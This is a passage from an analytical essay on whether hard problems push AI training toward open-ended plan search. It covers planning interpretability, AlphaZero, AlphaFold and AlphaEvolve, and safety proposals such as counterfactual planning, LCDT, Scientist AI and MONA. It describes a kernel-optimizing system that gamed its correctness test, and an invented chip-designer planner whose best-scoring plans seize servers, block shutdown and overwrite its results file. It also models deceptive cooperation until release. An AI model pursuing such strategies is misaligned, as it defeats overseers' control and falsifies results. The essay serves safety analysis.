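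In one middle layer, replacing the values for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability of choosing the right first move to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent. One connection in the network carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting the number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, had an effect large enough in more than a tenth of puzzles to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

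They could also read the player's second move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy. That alone would be weaker evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. The interventions show that Leela used this information, at least in puzzles chosen because they were likely to need look-ahead, but they do not show that it compared several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that Leela considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions.

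The puzzle game Sokoban provides better evidence of a whole planning process. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from reward alone, with no built-in world model or planning procedure. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the agent's internal state whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes from both ends and sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked.

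The team then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's internal state so that it represented the long route as the plan. When they edited the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time. The agent's plans also improved when the team made it stand still for five steps before acting. During training, it began to benefit from such pauses at around the same time as it began to form plans.

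*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its memory and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over.

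These results count against the idea that training on hard problems yields only a large collection of reflexes. Rewarding an agent for solving puzzles was enough to produce a search that nobody had programmed, roughly as Yudkowsky and Wentworth would predict. However, the agent searched only over ways of moving boxes around a small grid. The results support the claim that some hard problems lead training towards plan search, but they provide no evidence that the search must be open-ended.

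Learned habits can also override a plan that a network has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. In 87 per cent of these the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move even though its look-ahead was working normally. With less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

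This is close to what Turner and Pope describe, with a learned preference for safety blocking a plan that would have succeeded. Such a preference could also stop a system from using an instrumental strategy it has found. But the restraint in Leela was easy to remove. The engine played the winning moves after the researchers' adjustment, and also when it was given back its ordinary search procedure and enough time.

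### Planning inside language models

Language models handle much broader material than a chess network, so researchers have tested whether they plan too. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

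Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. They looked for such plans in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". The largest model usually did so, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, which suggests the model was using them.

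Couplets were harder. When the researchers boosted a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it about 40 per cent of the time, but the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several words ahead is rare in these models, though more common in larger ones. They also found different mechanisms for different tasks. Their explanation is that planning is hard to learn, so training exhausts simpler methods first. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that a general method will arrive early. But they also expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on the consequences of its own earlier words, as it does in some forms of reinforcement learning.

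Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses. They tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. But replacing that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the time. The other models kept referring back to the last word of the first line.

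These experiments are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, which are much larger and often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Small models may also fail to plan a rhyme only because they can get by without planning. In principle, a network can look quite far ahead without writing out any steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network with *k* layers that can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead when searching a graph, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. The paper shows that training can find this design, but only with carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning.

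A written plan isn't always good evidence of planning either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model that learned noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning. On one board, the model chose the best move available and wrote that it would force a win. But its plan had the opponent replying on an occupied square, and the same passage miscounted the pieces. The paper interprets this as the model responding to features of the prompt rather than searching from an accurate picture of the board. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) similarly reports that training agents on examples laid out as look-ahead can teach them the format without making their predictions reliable. Judging a model by its written reasoning can therefore overestimate how much it plans, or underestimate it if the model plans without writing the plan down.

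### How new a hard problem is

Learned skill works in situations that are enough like those in training, and it is hard to say in advance which situations will qualify. Almost every chess game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before. The DeepMind network could handle such positions because the rules and many of the patterns were familiar. Bush and colleagues' agent also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, though it had trained on neither.

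Leela's preference for safe moves usually works, but its reliance on that habit shows how skill can fail in an unfamiliar position. Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzles it got wrong most likely never came up in its training. They ran the search that normally produces Leela's training examples on those puzzles, and an average of 93 per cent of the search effort went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answer.

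There is no equivalent of Stockfish to supply billions of good answers about a disease that nobody can cure, but much of the work of finding a cure might still be familiar. Scientists have chosen compounds, designed experiments and interpreted odd results many times, and a system could learn all of this from what they did. A skilled system may find a cure with a short search if the cure needs only a new arrangement of these steps. But if it needs a step unlike anything in the training data, stored skill may not supply it, and some person or system will have to search a plan space broad enough to include it. Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement depends largely on how often important problems need such a step.

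## Narrow systems that outperform people

A system can find something new without searching widely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, taught itself chess well enough to beat the leading chess engine of its day while searching only over chess moves. In 2021 Ngo pointed out that AI systems already beat people at quite a few tasks without a search general enough even to attempt to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed. Narrow systems therefore refute only the crudest form of the claim, that all superhuman work needs open-ended search, which Yudkowsky never held. They are more useful for showing what makes open-ended search unnecessary, which depends on how each system works.

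### AlphaZero: deep search over legal moves

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates how the game will end. The search plays out many continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network gives a high probability or that have led to good positions, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the search uses the estimate to update its value for every move that led there. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), the network starts from random settings and learns only by playing against itself. The only reward is the result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

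*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists the knowledge DeepMind built into AlphaZero, mainly perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out what each move does and when the game is over. AlphaZero's world model is therefore exact but, like AlphaGo's, covers only the game. More chips would let it search deeper, but it has no way to represent buying them, because its inputs describe pieces on a board and its outputs are moves. DeepMind's engineers carried out the instrumental strategy of adding hardware when they gave AlphaZero thousands of specialised chips for its training.

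Garrett Baker, commenting on Raemon's essay, named two conditions that keep such a search contained. The world it works in must be small enough for its makers to state exactly what they want, and the system must be unable to infer that a larger world exists. Another commenter, Martin Randall, imagined a chess adviser that fails the second condition. It tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose. The adviser's goal is still to win at chess, but it can represent the opponent's private life.

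The same method also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. This lack of transfer is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. A shogi network takes in a shogi board and puts out shogi moves, so its failure at Go doesn't show whether anything it learned would carry over. Systems that read and write text aren't limited to one game's boards and moves.

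### AlphaFold: prediction with no plan

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to change together are often in contact in the folded protein. The network estimates how the parts of the chain lie relative to each other, turns this into atomic coordinates, and runs again a few times on its own output to improve the prediction. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the backbone of the chain was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

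AlphaFold was trained mainly to predict coordinates that matched structures laboratories had already measured. It can represent sequences and shapes, and its prediction doesn't change the protein's shape. It doesn't choose between options or carry out a plan, so it can't plan to buy hardware. Unlike AlphaZero, which shows that a search can be deep without being broad, AlphaFold shows that some hard scientific problems need no plan search when the system runs.

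However, people did a lot of searching beforehand. Biologists spent decades measuring the structures AlphaFold learned from, and DeepMind's researchers chose the problem and tried many network designs. Other researchers have since put structure predictors inside programs that do plan search over amino acid sequences, proposing one sequence after another until the predicted shape suits some purpose.

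### AlphaEvolve: a general model in a narrow loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user must first supply a working program, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and write an evaluator, a function that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database and prompts Google's Gemini language models to improve it, giving them other past attempts and their scores. It applies the suggested changes, runs the evaluator and stores promising results for later rounds.

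AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer multiplications than Strassen's that worked for ordinary numbers and could also be reused on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found its method by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 rounds of changes.

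Another result comes from Google's data centres, where AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing which machine should get each job. A machine out of memory can't take another job even if its processor is half idle, so poor choices waste capacity. Google tested the formula in a simulator built from past workloads before using it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. The formula only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

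AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to train Gemini, the model it runs on, by 1 per cent. Bostrom lists both extra computing power and self-improvement among the things most agents would want. But people set both tasks, and AlphaEvolve would have earned the same scores if Google had left the freed machines idle.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve includes a language model, Gemini, that can represent buying hardware, since it can generate instructions for renting a server. Novikov and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to list the allowed changes in advance, because the model can draw on general knowledge about the world. The search stays narrow because changes go only into the marked parts of the program and the score depends only on what happens when the evaluator runs it. In many of the mathematical tasks, each program also had a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. A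 program that tried to rent a server would gain nothing, provided that the machine running it had no means of renting one.

AlphaEvolve is poor evidence that a system with narrow knowledge can make discoveries. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models trained only on code, needed millions of suggestions from them, and did not improve with larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, and it improves when the model inside it does. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's expectation that generality comes by default, because part of the gain came from using a more general model in the search. AlphaEvolve also shows that a general model can do valuable work inside a narrow loop, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrict such models.

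Later work keeps the same arrangement. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of this kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google Cloud has turned AlphaEvolve into a product. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A person again writes the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

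### What the evaluator leaves open

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models and an evolutionary loop to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that some of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside programmers soon tried them, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

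This system's loop kept whatever scored well, and a kernel that skips the arithmetic scores well because it is very fast. Nobody had trained the system to deceive, and it needed no information about its makers. Turner and Pope warn that a thorough search tends to find the errors in its own scoring, and this applies here even though the task was as narrow as AlphaEvolve's.

The case also shows a difference between searching over moves and searching over code. Chess moves can't change the rule that determines the winner, but a kernel runs on a real computer, and in Sakana's test it could access memory that the checker relied on. The plan space therefore unintentionally included ways to interfere with the test. Similarly, a program in AlphaEvolve's loop that got around its 1,000-second limit could find better answers than its rivals, so the search would favour it unless the evaluator detected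 the violation. Taking this unauthorised computing time would be a small instrumental strategy, and the search could find it without any understanding that computing time is valuable.

Engineers can close such gaps when they think of them. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each proposed method before checking it, so that a nearly correct method couldn't pass. AlphaEvolve also made a widely used piece of neural-network code 32 per cent faster. The researchers tested each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The experts' check was practical because the code was short and they knew exactly what the right answer was.

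### Folding proteins and building nanosystems

Yudkowsky's main example of a task that could change the world is designing nanosystems, molecular machines that build things and work outside the laboratory. Ngo asked him which differences between this and predicting protein structures matter most, and Yudkowsky thought the question might be central to their disagreement. If designing nanosystems posed no new kind of challenge, he said, people could perhaps do it with an "AlphaFold 3" that was just as safe as AlphaFold 2. (The AlphaFold 3 that DeepMind released in 2024 predicts how molecules fit together and doesn't design machines.) Yudkowsky believed the task did pose a new kind of challenge. He argued that anyone who could explain why nobody had built such machines yet would be able to name the extra kinds of thinking involved.

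He didn't give Ngo a list, but he had named some of them earlier in the conversation. Nanosystems that work in the open air have to cope with many details of the real world. Science involves forming hypotheses about that world and designing experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results will distinguish between two hypotheses. He accepted that a system which only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be less dangerous than one doing active science. AlphaFold is close to the collider case because it learned from measurements people had made.

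Yudkowsky's record on AlphaFold is mixed. He expected in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but he told Ngo that he couldn't have predicted that a system with less general intelligence than a human would solve it by 2021. So a problem can seem to need very general intelligence until somebody finds a narrow way to solve it. Designing nanosystems could turn out the same way, though the surprise of AlphaFold doesn't make that likely.

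The three designs share three conditions, which suggest a more concrete answer to Ngo. The first is that people fixed the form of the output in advance, as legal moves, coordinates or edits to marked code. This is the loosest of the three, since marked code can contain almost anything. The second is an accurate score that is easy to obtain. The rules decide who has won a game, laboratories had already measured many protein structures, and a computer can count multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation, and say it excludes tasks that need manual experiments.

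Third, people posed the problem, which can be most of the work. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of AlphaEvolve's problems and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Designing a whole nanosystem meets none of these conditions at present. Nobody has a collection of working examples to learn from or a simulator that reliably predicts how such a machine would behave outdoors, and nobody has divided the job into questions with known forms of answer. Some parts of the job do meet the conditions, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target. Yudkowsky is right that the whole task differs from protein folding in these respects, but the difference may not be permanent, since better simulators and better-posed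 questions would reduce it.

Many other important problems lack at least one of these conditions. Founding a company has no fixed set of moves, and the score arrives years later. Negotiating a treaty has the same difficulties, and the two sides may not agree on what counts as success. AI safety research lacks an accurate score, because a system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly afterwards.

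Ngo suggested comparing such tasks by how much extra reward a system would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at the task itself. Yudkowsky replied with his example of human evolution, which is a fair warning that a system may learn abilities nobody rewarded, but Ngo's measure still shows which abilities training would favour most. AlphaFold would gain nothing from a model of people, since no person's behaviour affects where the atoms lie. A system running a company would gain a great deal, because customers and competitors decide whether it succeeds. Curing a disease involves both kinds of work. Finding a molecule that blocks a protein doesn't require a model of people, but persuading patients to join a trial and a regulator to approve the drug does.

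## Planners that do not model their own hardware or overseers

AlphaZero can't make plans involving people or computers because its world model covers only a board, but running a company or a drug trial takes a much broader model. Several researchers have therefore proposed systems that search freely for plans using a model of most of the world, but leave out a few chosen parts, such as the system itself, its computers or its supervisors. If this worked, open-ended search would not find the instrumental strategies that people worry about most, and the third of the four steps would fail.

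### Planning in an edited world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, works the idea out mathematically. His agent first learns to predict what follows from each action, as accurately as its data allow. Its designers then use these predictions to build a second world model, the planning world, which differs from reality on purpose. The agent finds the policy π that maximises the expected value of

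R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

in the planning world, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then carries out in the real world whatever action that policy picks.

Suppose a stop button works in reality but does nothing in the planning world. Pressing it there doesn't change the reward, so a plan that spends any effort guarding it scores slightly worse than one that doesn't. This holds even if the agent has no desire to obey anyone. Holtman compares such a button to a weapon the agent can't see. Designers can also add things to the planning world, such as a barrier around the agent's computer that nobody has to pay for, or powerful allies for the humans, so that the agent expects to lose any fight over resources.

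The agent might still build a second AI system to help it. It would probably not give that system a stop button, because the button would add nothing to the agent's score. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such helpers is unsolved.

### A chip designer and its data centre

In this invented example, a planner has to make a new processor run as fast as possible. Its best layout so far runs at 3.0 gigahertz, and at six o'clock an engineer will stop the program and read the speed from a results file. The planner can edit the layout and, because of a mistake in its setup, can also send commands to any computer in the building. Its world model might cover only the chip, or also the data centre where the planner runs.

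| Plan | Predicted score, model of the chip only | Predicted score, model of chip and data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current layout | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Move the memory closer to the cores | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Take another team's servers and search for a better layout | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Block the six o'clock stop and keep searching | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Write "100" in the results file | 3.0 | 100 |

With the chip-only model, the planner moves the memory. It can still send the commands in the last three rows, but its model predicts that they won't change the layout, so they score the same as doing nothing. With the larger model, the same search ranks those three plans highest. The last plan ranks first because the planner's score comes from the file, not the chip. Holtman illustrates this problem with an agent that tampers with the sensor counting its paperclips.

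The chip-only planner has no reason to protect its machine or to avoid damaging it. If one command would free electricity for a test bench by cutting power to the planner's own servers, its model could include the extra electricity but not the loss of the servers. Holtman warns of a similar problem in an agent whose model contains its computer but treats the agent's actions as coming from outside. Such an agent is mostly indifferent to the parts between the computer's inputs and outputs, and may push them aside to reach the inputs.

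Leaving out the hardware also causes errors when the hardware affects the result. If the new chip is meant for the data centre where the planner runs, the planner's model must include how much heat the cooling system can remove. Holtman's main designs avoid much of this problem by keeping the model of the physical world accurate and changing only the software that the modelled computer runs. The chip designer could then use a complete model of the cooling system while planning as if a different program were running on the servers. This is better than leaving the data centre out of the model, but the planner would make mistakes about anything that depends on the real program.

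A planner can also learn about its hardware or overseers from data, even if its designers left them out of its model. If engineers stop jobs at six every day, many of the simulations in the planner's records will end without a result. A learner that has to predict which simulations finish will do better if it represents something that stops them, even if nobody has told it about engineers. Holtman describes a subtler case, in which every action in the records came from the agent's own computer. A learned model could then fit the records perfectly by calculating what that computer would have done, instead of using the action under consideration. He expects that a preference for simpler models, together with some random actions in the records, will usually prevent this.

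### Planners that do not model minds

Yudkowsky's version of the idea restricts how an AI can think about minds. Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, used "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Its page *Behaviorist genie* describes one that can understand matter and technology very well but can think about minds only through a short list of approved, simple models. The name refers to the psychologists who studied behaviour without discussing what went on inside people's heads.

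The restriction is meant to prevent several problems. An AI with a poor model of its programmers will find it hard to manipulate them, and one that can't model its own mind in detail will find it harder to improve itself. It also won't simulate people so accurately that the simulations can suffer, or work out what some distant superintelligence might want from it. Yudkowsky thought such a genie might still achieve something important enough to change the world's prospects, and he thought the same of few other restricted designs.

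Such a planner would be hard to build. The AI would have to detect every attempt to model a person or anything that people partly affect, which includes almost everything in a city. Arbital also considers having human monitors approve each new subject, but notes that this would be difficult if the AI proposed a new one every second (86,400 decisions a day).

Christiano made two objections in a comment on the entry. The first was about competition. He said it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. If an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, he thinks something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. This second objection is a persuasive reason not to rely on the restriction alone, and Arbital concedes that a behaviourist genie would still need most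 other safety problems solved. But the objection doesn't show that the restriction is useless as an additional safeguard.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a better reason for building planners that do not model their overseers in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and the design looks good to the people checking it. If the AI knows nothing about people, the most likely explanation is that the design is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge. The argument applies even if the AI is not hostile, because a design that looks good is sometimes easier to find than one that is good.

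They also saw how hard it is to keep information about people out of a task. A transit system is for people to use, so even stating the task reveals something about them. Because somebody chose them, abstract puzzles also reveal something about people, though less.

A plan made without any model of people can also hurt them. The chip designer might choose a solvent that cleans silicon slightly faster but poisons the factory's workers, because its model contains no workers. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument partly answers this concern, since the planner could not have disguised the solvent and a chemist who reads the plan has a fair chance of noticing it. This helps with harms an expert would recognise, but not with a new compound whose effects nobody knows.

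In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger examined a related proposal called "STEM AI". The system would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it did not model anything else. It might be able to solve problems in protein folding and nanotechnology. But Hubinger thought it likely that the best possible solver of such problems would have instrumental goals that conflict with people's, so safety would depend on training not producing that solver. He also pointed out that a system that models only scientific problems could create another that models the rest of the world, which is much like Holtman's problem with helpers.

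He also worried that STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe for people, because its own safety comes from not modeling people. It might speed up the technology needed to build more dangerous systems without making those systems any safer.

### Treating other people's choices as fixed

An AI could also know all about people but ignore its own influence on them. Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed this in 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. Under "lonely" CDT, or LCDT, the agent starts with an ordinary causal diagram of the world. Before choosing, it finds every path from its own choice to somebody else's and cuts the last link. It replaces the other person's response with a fixed guess that doesn't depend on what it does, and it treats its own later choices the same way.

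Shimi and Hubinger tested this on a simple model of deception. An agent faces a series of choices that look alike, some in training, where an overseer is watching, and others after release. Defecting ends the game and scores 1 point in training or 4 after release. Cooperating scores 0 and continues the game. With one choice of each kind, an agent that always defects scores 1. An agent that defects half the time scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5 on average, so it does better by sometimes cooperating in the hope of reaching release. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does will affect the overseer, so it sees no benefit in cooperating, always defects, and gets caught in training. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because an AI that misbehaves under observation is much less dangerous than one that waits until after release.

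LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it plans as if asking won't change what they do. It also needs a diagram in which every agent is labelled. If the diagram represents a person as interacting cells, with no single part labelled as an agent, LCDT no longer stops the agent from planning to influence that person. Shimi and Hubinger expected LCDT to be most useful for simulating how a careful person with many assistants would answer a question, since a simulator doesn't need to influence anybody.

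Commenters pointed out that an LCDT agent that burns a man's kite must assume this won't change what he does next, so it predicts that he will keep flying a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger was willing to accept such contradictions in an agent that only simulates. But a commenter replied that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it expects its future self to produce the same output anyway. It might also do great harm to people for a tiny gain.

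Although the agent thinks it can't affect a person's choice, it can still change what that choice does. If someone is about to press one of two buttons, for example, the agent can swap the wires so that each button does the other's job. It would have no reason to hide this, so its developers might catch it in training. The commenter who raised the case answered that correcting the tricks people notice would leave the ones they don't. The reply included a concession that LCDT doesn't specify what developers should do after catching bad behaviour.

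### Scientist AI

In the proposals so far, designers remove knowledge or make the planner ignore it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would remove preferences instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists three properties of agents: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and motivated behaviour. Their "Scientist AI" would keep only intelligence, which it would use to explain the world and draw conclusions from the explanations. It could understand data centres, overseers and stop buttons, because it would have no reason to act on this knowledge unless it preferred some outcomes to others.

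Bengio and colleagues want to achieve this partly through training designed to avoid goals. They also want guardrails for questions that allow several different outputs, such as when a user gives contradictory conditions. Scientist AI would also treat the truth of a statement separately from the fact that someone made it. If a company announces that its drug is safe, the system should record the announcement as something the company had reasons to say, and assess the drug's safety separately. This matters because a model trained only to imitate human writing may pick up the motives behind it.

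LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, bases its design on the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. In July 2026 it released a mathematical safety case for the design, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets out a framework for a system that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own. This is the most developed formal argument among these proposals, but a proof about an idealised predictor doesn't establish that a trained network will behave like one.

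Even an honest prediction can cause the event it predicts. If people trust a system that predicts a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. An AI rewarded for accuracy might then choose a prediction because giving it would make it come true. Holtman describes a "counterfactual oracle", based on earlier work by others, that predicts what would happen if its screen stayed blank. Its world model leaves out its own answer, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. Its predictions are harder to use if people facing a blank screen would consult another oracle. It also has to learn what happens when the screen is blank, which never occurs in normal use. The earlier design solved this by occasionally hiding an answer.

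### Hypothetical problems and real ones

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a planner similar to several of these designs. Ngo imagined a system that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan, and supposed that someone gives it a fictional situation. He thought this was different from an agent trying to get something in its own world. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner might be safer because it wouldn't be trying to change the real world, but he thought it would still be dangerous.

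He had two doubts even about a planner that saw only imaginary problems. First, training might not produce such a planner, just as natural selection didn't produce animals that care only about having descendants. Second, a plan whose text would corrupt the minds of imaginary operators might also corrupt the minds of the real people reading it.

His main objection was that someone could give the planner the real world as its next hypothetical, which would make it as dangerous as any other powerful planner without changing anything inside it. Soares suggested that readers might see a difference between a system that describes plans and one that carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said that a single line of code outside the planner would remove the difference.

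The chip designer example supports both sides of this exchange. The same search produces both columns of the table, so anyone who adds the data centre to the model gets the dangerous rankings without altering the planner. Until someone does, the planner moves the memory and leaves the servers alone. Its safety is therefore real, but Yudkowsky's argument shows that it depends on what people give the planner, which they can control if few of them have access and all of them are careful. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted that this kind of safety is real, since in the same conversation he guessed that the first workable solution to alignment would be 98 per cent about getting an AI not to think about dangerous topics it doesn't need.

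The objection is harder to answer for Scientist AI, which is supposed to know about the real world from the start. A scaffold could turn its answers into actions, as with Christiano's adviser.

### Keeping a trained model ignorant

All the proposals that remove knowledge assume developers can keep it out. The best evidence that they sometimes can is Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and the models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine could look up what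 was removed and use it.

Models can also infer facts that their training data never states. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example had named it. Removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may therefore leave enough clues for a model to infer it.

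Existing language models already contain a good deal of information about their own situation. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several of them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Nobody had tried to keep this kind of information out of these models, so the result doesn't show what careful filtering could achieve.

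Filtering text may not be enough. Developers often use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and people sometimes add a different kind of random noise when they run a finished model. An abstract in LawZero's list of papers raises the possibility that this difference gives a model a "training awareness" signal that doesn't depend on its data. If a model could detect the difference, it would have a clue about whether it was in training, and filtering its text could not remove that clue.

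Training text about AI also affects how a model behaves. In January 2026 Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models the same size as O'Brien's on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. This result supports choosing carefully what a model learns about AI, which is different from teaching it nothing.

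None of these experiments tried to stop a capable planner from learning about its own hardware, which would be much harder than keeping it ignorant of biological weapons. Knowledge of how to make such weapons is rare and specialised, whereas people and computers appear in almost everything people write. A system that designs chips also has to understand computers. Its developers could try to hide only the fact that it runs on one, but a system that knows what computers do, and that programs like itself run on them, could infer that fact in one step.

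## Limits on a planner's horizon, effort and reward

The chip designer moved its memory and left the servers alone only because its model didn't include the data centre. Even if its model covered everything, including the engineer who stops the job at six, it might still leave the servers and the engineer alone if interfering with them gained it nothing. *Task-scoped search* is plan search limited to the means, time and effort that one assigned task allows. Such a system could know that seizing servers works and still have no reason to do it, so the last of the four steps, which goes from finding an instrumental strategy to adopting it, would fail.

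### Approval in place of results

Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to maximise its total reward over a whole task, so an action that earns no immediate reward still gets credit if it makes a later reward possible. This is how a chess program learns to sacrifice a pawn for an attack, and how a system could learn to tamper with the sensor that measures its success.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting this link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. Where ordinary training uses a discounted sum of present and later rewards, as Holtman's agent does, MONA pushes the system at each step t to maximise only

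rₜ + Aₜ

where rₜ is the reward for that step and Aₜ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which several actions together earn a high reward that the designers would not have wanted to give. It does not address single-step hacks, such as flattering a user.

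### Three tests

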